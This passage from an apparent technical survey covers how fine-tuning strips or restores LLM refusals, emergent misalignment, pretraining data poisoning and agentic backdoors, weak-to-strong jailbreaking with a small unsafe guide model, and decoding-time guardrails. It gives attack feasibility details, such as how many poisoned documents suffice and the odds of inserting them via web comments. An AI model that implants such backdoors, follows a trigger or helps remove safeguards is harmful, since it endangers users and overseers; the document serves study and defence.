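p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Training on a refusal raises s in proportion to 1 − p, and training on a harmful answer lowers s in proportion to p. Both act on the same score through the same weights, so their gradients are exactly opposite. For real examples, the gradients are only approximately opposite because the requests and wording differ.

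Attacks and repairs both work quickly because a training example changes a model most when it contradicts the model's confident predictions. A single example of a refusal therefore has a large effect on a model that has stopped refusing, but adds little to one that already refuses.

The size of the model should matter little. The researchers prove, under assumptions about the shape of the training problem, that the number of steps needed depends on the effective number of directions, which is small, and not on the number of parameters. In their experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over the example. The proof covers only how fast a model learns the example itself. The evidence that the model will then refuse other requests comes from the overlap between gradients and from the tests.

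Guo and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They measured how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights and compared the 64 most sensitive directions in each part of the model. The top direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Training on 100 harmless examples increased the maximum sensitivity in one part of the last layer 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They also confirmed that repair takes few examples. Ten refusal examples brought attack success back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000.

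If safety depends on so few directions, it may be possible to repair a model without any training. Han and Takahashi calculate a safety direction v from the original model and change a weight matrix W of the fine-tuned one by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along v, and λ sets how much. The change has rank 1, and anyone can attach it to other models derived from the same original. On the eight Llama models, it raised the safety score by 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. The Qwen models also became safer, but their over-refusal and general ability worsened more. The researchers did not test optimised attacks, and they warn that publishing safety directions also helps people who want to remove them.

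### Who gets to train the model last

Attack and repair take similarly few examples, but Zhang and colleagues searched 256 candidates to find the refusal they used for repair. They looked for an example that would bring the model close to the original on harmful requests while keeping it close to the fine-tuned version on the customer's task. The search requires a copy of the original model, which a provider has. It takes modest effort, because the same example then worked on all the models.

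Less carefully chosen examples also work quite well. The researchers damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat until it answered 95% of harmful requests, then tried refusals from 11 specific categories. The best, about illegal activity, reduced the attack success rate to 0.6%, and the worst, about malicious software, reduced it to 16.4%. Three general refusals reduced it to at most 0.3%. So training on almost any refusal repairs most of the damage, and the search only removes the rest.

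An attacker might also try to sabotage the repair in advance. In one experiment, the harmful training data included the question that the repair would use, paired with a harmful answer. In another, the attacker trained the model to misbehave mainly when a request contained a hidden trigger. The refusal example brought the Llama model's attack success rate to zero in both experiments, but Mistral's rate stayed at 18% in the trigger experiment.

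The order of training matters far more than the choice of example. The provider of a hosted model can add a refusal example after every customer's fine-tuning job and test the result before anyone uses it. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its last training step. A company worried about the safety of a fine-tuned model it has downloaded can repair it in minutes, but someone who wants a model without safeguards will skip the repair.

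A repaired model is also unlikely to resist a second attack. In Guo and colleagues' tests, models with extra safety training had an attack success rate of zero, but 100 harmless examples raised it to between 60% and 86%. The Llama model with 256 extra refusals ended up worse than the one with none. The simplified case also suggests that extra refusals offer little protection. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which is much harder than restoring them afterwards.

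### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of this behaviour disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

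Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of refusals, and a test by Rao, Gong and colleagues in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) supports the distinction. Their misaligned models gave bad answers to ordinary questions but showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests. A provider that only checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests could miss the problem.

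Bad advice in a single field can have the same effect as bad code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. Steering the trained model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, at best halved this share.

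To test where misbehaviour spreads, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks in the same subject. So a model trained to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a medical text. Some prompts also offer little opportunity for harm, since it is hard to write a coherent but dangerous summary of a passage about mathematics.

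The intervention can be tiny in terms of the weights it changes. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a matrix made of one column b and one row aᵀ:

W′ = W + baᵀ.

A 5,000-by-5,000 matrix W has 25 million weights, but the adapter has only 10,000 numbers to train. For an input x, the adapter adds (a · x)b to the layer's output. The direction b is always the same, and its scale depends on how well the input matches a, so the adapter works like steering whose strength depends on the text. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters by training a single adapter of this kind on bad financial advice.

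Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. One proposal is that it strengthens a persona, or character, that the model can already imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in an unmodified model shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 28% to zero, and adding them to the unmodified model caused misalignment of up to 45%. This is good evidence that the directions matter, and it suggests that developers could prevent the problem during training, although editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency.

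### How easily it reverses

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a model trained on insecure code lost its misalignment completely after further training on 200 harmless examples. Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers from each of the 12 combinations, and most combinations reduced misalignment almost to zero, whichever task had caused it.

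Reversing emergent misalignment took 200 examples, and the dataset used to cause it had 6,000. This doesn't show that reversing it is easier, because the researchers may not have needed the whole dataset. When Rao and colleagues checked their model at regular intervals, misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on the bad advice began.

The same researchers also question how robust the repair is. They trained their model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples removed the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the apparently rapid recovery was largely a side effect of answer length, although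 by their own description the model still recovered soon after the good advice started. The experiment casts more doubt on how long a repair lasts than on whether it works.

Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment themselves, but they argue that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. One earlier study had found that the adapter's weights changed abruptly just as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also saw one such jump, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later rounds of training.

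The measurements add further uncertainty. In these tests, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a second model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers scoring below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the misalignment rate can shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers or the thresholds change. The rate also does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that gives dangerous financial advice out of incompetence can look the same as one that has taken on a malicious character.

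## 250 poisoned documents among billions of words

Ten examples can undo a model's safety training partly because the fine-tuning data contains nothing else. Pretraining, which produces the base model, uses billions of words, many of them from websites where anyone can publish. Someone could therefore publish documents meant to change a future model, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

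### A trigger for gibberish

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so ordinary tests miss it. Souly and colleagues implanted a simple one that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that this behaviour is easy to measure in a base model. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests would show only after post-training had taught the model to refuse them.

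The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers unlikely. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ … pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n).

The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. A model that picks evenly among 50 tokens at every step produces text with a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly degraded at that point.

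The researchers trained four sizes of model with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. No model with 100 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor, but models of all sizes did with 250 or 500, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

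The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of the data, the share Yiming Zhang and colleagues used in 2024.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
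|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attack's success depended on the share of the training data that is poisoned, an attacker would need over 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest, and millions for a model trained on trillions of tokens. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, collecting more text does not protect a model, and it gives attackers more places to put their documents.

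The figure of 250 was the smallest of the three tested that worked, and has no special significance beyond that. Anthropic's charts show the backdoor appearing after the two larger models had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and after the smallest had been trained on 150 to 250.

### Why the clean text does not dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the larger amount of clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger.

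Poison that aims at a model's general behaviour does seem to get diluted. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday requests, written by another model told to favour, for example, Catholicism. They filtered out every visible reference to Catholicism, but the fine-tuned models still named it as their favourite religion far more often. The share of poisoned examples mattered here, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) likewise found that a general loss of quality grows with the poisoned share ε, approximately as Cεᵃ for constants C and a. Clean examples can counteract a general preference or loss of quality because they bear on the same behaviour.

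### Changing the mixture, the order and the stage

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further checks by resuming training from a published copy of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its original training. They used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Success rates were similar for poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned texts.

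A model processes texts in batches and updates its weights after each batch. When batches contained many poisoned texts, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates. In another test, the researchers added batches of only poisoned text early, halfway through or almost at the end of Pythia's training. Four batches were enough each time, however much clean text the model had already processed. But those four batches held about 4,000 texts, so the number needed is constant only for a given backdoor and a given way of mixing poisoned and clean text.

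Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. A curve fitted to the results implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned ones, though the researchers warn that such curves are sensitive to the data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes. The order of the examples mattered more than in pretraining. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

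Training against the behaviour itself worked much faster. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor worked less than 30% of the time, and 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated Pythia's. These examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had implanted, which a real defender would have to guess.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

A model that writes gibberish does little damage, and Souly and colleagues did not determine whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned documents. Their largest model is also small by 2026 standards, with about a ninth as many parameters as the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

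Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The trigger made the agent run a harmful command. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then post-trained the models on clean data. The table shows how often the agents produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

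| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is an unusual string planted in the material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

If every request had the same chance of success, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7%. But an agent may encounter a trigger many times, and one harmful command can be enough for an attack to succeed. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

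The backdoor survived post-training, which made the models produce the command more often. The base models rarely produced it because they had not yet learned the format in which agents receive their tasks. A developer who tested only the base model would probably have missed the backdoor.

This backdoor needed far more than 250 documents. By the researchers' figures, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 with the planted trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching run with the full amount. They tested each smaller amount only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for harmful actions, because all three model sizes trained on 100 billion tokens, with the same number and share. It does suggest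 that larger models learn more from the same poison. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of model size. The poisoned text praised one company over a rival and contained no trigger. When it made up 0.1% of the training data, it shifted the base models' preferences by about 20 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction training, a shift of 7.4 points remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but only 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. Post-training may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that it never encounters. The models were also smaller than most of those in the agent experiments, so the two results don't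 directly conflict.

### Getting into the training data

All of these experiments placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data. An outsider has to publish them and hope that a developer collects them. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data was always the attackers' main difficulty, so knowing how many they need helps them little.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that outsiders add to public web pages as comments. They simulated the process on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters of an open training dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is then

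0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts for 250 documents to survive. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to one million attempts, which they consider feasible if the attacker automates the work. Spam protection that the researchers couldn't observe may make it harder, and commercial developers may filter differently.

The filters removed most pages, but poisoned pages passed at a rate not significantly different from the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training, and this step was much more selective. Random characters of the kind used in gibberish backdoors survived in 1.2% of documents, so about 21,000 poisoned documents would have to reach this stage for 250 to remain. Claims that one company was better than another survived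 in 65% of documents.

### Inspecting the data

A filter that looks for an unusually large amount of similar material will miss 250 documents in 260 billion tokens. A developer can instead check each document and tolerate many false alarms. If all the documents in the largest model's data were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million. Wrongly discarding 0.1% of them would remove 155,000 clean documents, over 600 for each poisoned one, but would barely harm the model. The filter could also miss some poisoned documents. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments, although an attacker could respond by publishing more.

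Poisoned documents can be hard to recognise. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical text. In *Phantom Transfer*, none of 11 ways of cleaning the data reliably stopped the attack, including rewriting every answer and using a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. That model flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, though the same kind of filter caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset. However, most of the *Phantom Transfer* datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which would be very hard to achieve in pretraining.

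Developers can also judge documents by their origin. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Websites can help by requiring accounts and limiting how often people can post.

### Testing the finished model

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. The defender doesn't know the trigger but may be able to recover it from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that poisoned them. The scanner makes the model output memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and tests whether they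 affect the model as a trigger would. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft had added the backdoors to existing models, so the results may not apply to large models poisoned during pretraining. The scanner also works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code.

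Other methods examine the model's internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that found phrases close in meaning to a hidden trigger, which could help an investigator search for it, although none of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switch a model's language, and found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Ablating some features suppressed the language switch, but the best detectors did not necessarily control it, so finding them may not be enough to remove a backdoor.

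If a backdoor escapes all these checks, an agent still has to carry out the harmful action. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what agents may do, screening commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Defenders don't need to know the trigger to take these precautions. People who can't inspect the training data can take them too, including companies that download an open-weight model and customers who use a hosted one.

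## A small model that guides a large one

Unlike poisoned documents, which act during training, a small model can redirect a large one after training has ended, without changing the large model's weights or activations. Both models run on the same unfinished text, and the small one's predictions influence which token comes next. Researchers developed the idea mainly to save computation, because developers normally repeat post-training for every size of model. One stage of post-training for a model with 405 billion parameters took 11,776 GPU-hours, according to *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024).

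### Copying the effect of training

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use a small model in two versions, before and after post-training. For every token, they divide the trained version's probability by the untrained version's, then multiply the large base model's probability by the result:

new(v) ∝ large(v) × trained(v) / untrained(v),

where ∝ means that the software still has to scale the results so that they add up to 100%. They call this proxy tuning.

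Suppose a user types "How do I bake bread?" and the next token can only be "How", "Mix" or "Boil". "How" would start another question, which is how base models often continue. "Mix" would start a correct answer, and "Boil" a wrong one.

| Next token | Large base model | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Ratio | Large model after proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How" | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 10% |
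| "Mix" | 45% | 25% | 45% | 1.8 | 81% |
| "Boil" | 5% | 25% | 45% | 1.8 | 9% |

The small model has learned to answer questions but can't predict whether bread starts with mixing or boiling, so the ratio is the same for both tokens. "Mix" therefore remains nine times as likely as "Boil" in the large model, which now usually answers the question.

Liu and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-70B, using two versions of the Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters.

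| Test | 70B base model | 7B trained model | 70B with proxy tuning | 70B fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Over these four measures and a multiple-choice test, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. In mathematics it closed only about half. With a small model specialised in programming as the guide, proxy tuning greatly improved the 13B base model, from 33.7% to 65.7% on one coding test, and helped the 70B model less. However, the guided models did worse than the small specialist alone in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that general pretraining on a larger scale adds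 little once a model has specialised.

Users can adjust the strength of the guidance. On questions that invite common misconceptions, answers became more truthful as the guidance got stronger, but beyond a fairly low strength they also became less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

The basic method requires models with the same vocabulary, because it multiplies probabilities token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by combining predictions for bytes, the units in which computers store text. It used two versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to guide Llama-3.1-8B, and the guided model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small trained model.

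### Inserting a word where the large model is unsure

Nudging, the method from Fei and colleagues, needs only one small model, which has already had post-training. The large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, which was 30% or 40% in the main experiments. The small model then supplies one word, and the large model continues from there.

In one example, a girl eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama-2-70B added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered three. When a seven-billion-parameter chat model inserted some words into the large model's answer, the large model worked out each person's share and correctly added 1 + 2 + 3. Most of the inserted words only organise the answer, such as "Great" or the "1." of a numbered list.

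The table shows average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, common sense, symbol puzzles and general knowledge. The large models were 7 to 14 times the size of the small ones, which typically supplied about 10% of the tokens.

| Large model | Small model | Large base model alone | Small model alone | Nudging | Large model, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
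| Gemma-2-27B | 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The nudged Llama-2-70B outscores the fully trained version only because of one test, which asks which side of a coin faces up after several people have or haven't flipped it. The fully trained model tended to answer that the chance of tails was 50%. Without this test, the fully trained model would lead by 58.6 to 57.9. Nudging therefore roughly matches full training for this model, which is still remarkable given how few words are inserted.

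The two models together can also succeed at tasks where each would usually fail alone. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B succeeded 7% of the time and the small Gemma 5%, but together they succeeded 86% of the time. Presumably the small model's words led the large one to work through the letters in steps. In the Gemma experiments, using a larger base model helped a great deal, while using a larger guide helped little more.

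On a smaller sample of the same tests, Nudging scored about 5 to 10 points higher than proxy tuning. It also takes less computation, because proxy tuning runs three models for every token. An efficient version of Nudging added only about 15% to the computation needed to run Llama-2-70B.

### Why uncertainty marks the right places

Nudging has to find the positions where post-training would have changed the answer, without access to a post-trained large model. To test whether the base model's uncertainty could reveal these positions, Fei and colleagues compared base models with their existing post-trained versions. They counted a position as changed if the post-trained model's first choice was outside the base model's top three. On school maths problems, the base model gave its top token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the changed ones.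 Where that probability was below 10%, the base and post-trained Llama-2-70B models disagreed more than 90% of the time.

A base model has learned from many kinds of text. In that text, a question may be followed by another question, a curt reply or a long explanation, so the model spreads its probability over several openings. Post-training mainly determines which kind of text the model writes. Halfway through a sum, both models usually predict the same next number, so a guide has little to change. This fits the earlier finding that training barely changes predictions that are already confident.

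The small model also has to suggest a suitable word. At the changed positions, the large trained model's first choice was among the small model's top three 58% to 88% of the time for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but only 38% to 47% of the time for OLMo.

### Guiding fewer tokens, and only with confidence

Newer methods use uncertainty in a similar way but replace the guide's words with scores. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, train a value model to estimate how good an answer will be if a given token comes next. Where the base model's entropy is high, the software adjusts the probabilities by

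new(v) ∝ base(v) × exp(βV(v)),

where V is the estimate and β sets its influence. Elsewhere, the base model continues unaided.

On most tests, Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters matched their official post-trained versions when the value model steered 20% to 40% of the tokens. Steering more than 80% brought no further improvement and sometimes made the answers worse. Harmful requests required more steering than ordinary ones because they left the models uncertain more often.

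In these experiments, the value model was as large as the model it steered. In another test, value models with 3 or 4 billion parameters also worked on models with 8 to 14 billion, often while steering even fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues scored the answers with a model from the same series as the one they had used to train the value models, so the two may share biases. A check with GPT-4o as the judge showed similar trends.

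Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, stay closer to Nudging by inserting tokens where the model is uncertain. They choose the tokens with a reward model, which scores whole answers, instead of having a small trained model write them.

The large model's uncertainty shows where help may be useful, but the guide may be just as uncertain. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, studied a guide with only four million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a larger model proposes. At most tokens, its decision was close to a coin toss. They measure its confidence as

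C = log 2 − H,

where H is the entropy of the decision. A 55/45 split between accepting and rejecting gives a confidence of 0.005, and a 95/5 split gives 0.49. The software multiplies this by a score that is higher for rarer words, and uses the guide only if the product is high enough. It therefore mostly ignores words like "the".

The selective method skipped about half of the interventions. On three safety tests with five models of three to eight billion parameters, a judging model rated its results above those of constant guidance in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, much of the improvement was in helpfulness. For the three Mistral models, it scored worse on harmlessness in eight of nine comparisons. A provider that uses such a guide mainly for safety might therefore do better with constant guidance on those models, even if the answers are less helpful.

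### When the guide knows less than the large model

Nudging has proved less reliable on newer models. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested it on pairs drawn from nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Some pairs did much better than the base model alone and others much worse. Choosing two models from the same family did not guarantee good results, since pairs of Qwen models did badly on all six tests.

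Scores tended to be lower when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. The researchers explain that a guide may struggle at the same difficult points as the base model, and one bad word can leave the base model more uncertain, which triggers further interventions. But when they capped interventions at 15% of tokens, the difficult pairs of models did even worse, because the cap also blocked useful words. Frequent intervention is therefore a sign that the models are poorly matched, and a developer could check for it on a few questions before running a full test. The 20% figure doesn't apply to every kind of guide, since the value models in Hu and colleagues' tests did well while steering more tokens than that.

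Gan and colleagues propose blending the guide's and the base model's probabilities at uncertain positions instead of just using the guide's token. The guide's weight depends mainly on the probability each model assigns to its top token. If that probability is 60% for the guide and 30% for the base model, the guide gets about two-thirds of the weight. Blending improved results for difficult pairs by up to 50%.

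Blending doesn't help much if the guide is confident and wrong. In a second paper, *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), the same three researchers used general chat models to guide Mathstral-7B, a maths specialist. The guides were slightly larger than Mathstral but lacked its specialist training. Mathstral solved 79% of school maths problems alone, about 76% with three of the guides, and only 28% with the fourth, Qwen3-8B.

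In 85% of the wrong answers with Qwen3-8B, the correct number appeared somewhere in the text. The guide had made the token that ends an answer less likely, so the model kept writing after solving the problem, and the marking program picked up a later number. The drop therefore exaggerates the loss of mathematical ability, but any software that relies on the last number would make the same mistake.

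A specialist model can also be confident when it writes malicious code or recommends a dangerous drug, in which case Nudging never consults the guide. Gan and colleagues' method can intervene in these answers because it checks the specialist's activations after the first few tokens instead of relying on uncertainty. If the activations suggest a harmful answer, the software takes a safety direction from the guide, converts it to fit the specialist's activations and steers the next 50 tokens. On a programming model, this slightly reduced the share of insecure code, from 18% to 14%, compared with 17% for Nudging, and barely changed programming ability.

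### An unsafe guide

A small model without safeguards can guide a large one, just as a safe small model can. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, using five open-weight models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. The attack success rate was at least 99% for every model on two sets of harmful requests.

Three of the five models answered between 68% and 97% of these requests without guidance, so the two Llama-2 models, which answered at most 1.3%, provide much stronger evidence. The attack works largely because safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. The small model changes how the answer begins, and its influence fades as the large model continues from its own knowledge. For the Llama-2 models, a judging model rated the resulting answers as more harmful than the small model's own.

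Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence, briefly training Llama-2-13B to make 200 harmful answers less likely. This hardly affected its mathematics scores, but it reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of 20%. It worked better against attacks that change how the software samples tokens, reducing their success by 20 to 40 points.

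All five models date from 2023, and the researchers did not test hosted models. The harmless experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows that this kind of guidance also works on a newer base model. It doesn't show how an unsafe guide would affect a newer chat model, especially a chat model trained to stop partway through a harmful answer.

For open-weight models, the attack adds little to what people can already do. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusal direction with little compute, which makes the small guiding model unnecessary. The risk matters more for hosted models, where outsiders can't remove the refusal direction.

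### What providers reveal

Guidance by multiplication multiplies the large model's probabilities for the next token by the small models' ratio, so the software needs access to those probabilities. It also has to add the chosen token to the reply and have the large model continue from there. An ordinary chat app doesn't provide the probabilities or let the user build a reply this way.

Liu and colleagues met both obstacles when they tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and it always started a new reply instead of continuing a partial one. They could therefore guide only one token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Guidance from a small model trained on recent news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

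They urge developers to share output probabilities so that customers can adapt a model without access to its weights. If a provider also lets customers continue partial replies, someone could use the same access to guide the model with an unsafe small model. As a compromise, the provider could reveal a few probabilities but refuse to continue partial replies. Customers could still see how confident the model is about a short answer, but they couldn't guide a long answer token by token.

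Hiding most probabilities is a weaker restriction on its own, because nudging needs only the top token's probability and a way to continue the text. Zhao and colleagues also note that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct probabilities that an interface withholds. A provider that wants to let customers guide its model could run the customer's small model on its own servers and check the combined answer before releasing it.

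### A small trusted model as a guardrail

A provider can see all of its own model's probabilities, so it can use guidance to protect the model without revealing anything to customers. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) protected Llama-2-13B-Chat with a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to stop partway through a harmful answer. Training a small model to do this takes much less compute than training a large one.

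Simply mixing the two models' predictions worked poorly. A strong influence from the small model caused refusals of harmless requests and lowered mathematics scores, while a weak influence gave too little protection when a reply began with harmful text.

Wang and colleagues therefore use disagreement between the models as a warning sign. The small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the software accepts or rejects each one by comparing it with the two models' combined predictions. In each group of seven tokens, the software accepted a clearly higher share for maths problems than for harmful requests, especially near the start of the answer.

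If the share is high, the software favours tokens that are likely under both models, but follows the large model when that model's most likely tokens are not among them. If the share is low, it also allows tokens that are likely only under the small model, so a refusal becomes possible even if the large model alone would almost never have started one. The researchers report that this made the large model better at stopping harmful answers and kept it helpful. It also made the model faster, because a large model can check several drafted tokens at once.

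Disagreement can also be harmless, as a model with 1.1 billion parameters may disagree with a much larger one about advanced chemistry or an unusual programming language because it knows less. School maths problems are a fairly easy test of this, so false alarms could be more common on specialist questions. The small model may also miss subtle harm that it doesn't understand, a limit that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge for small guides in general. A provider with a highly capable model may be safer using disagreement to trigger a closer check than letting the small model change the answer directly.

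## Cheap monitors on hosted models

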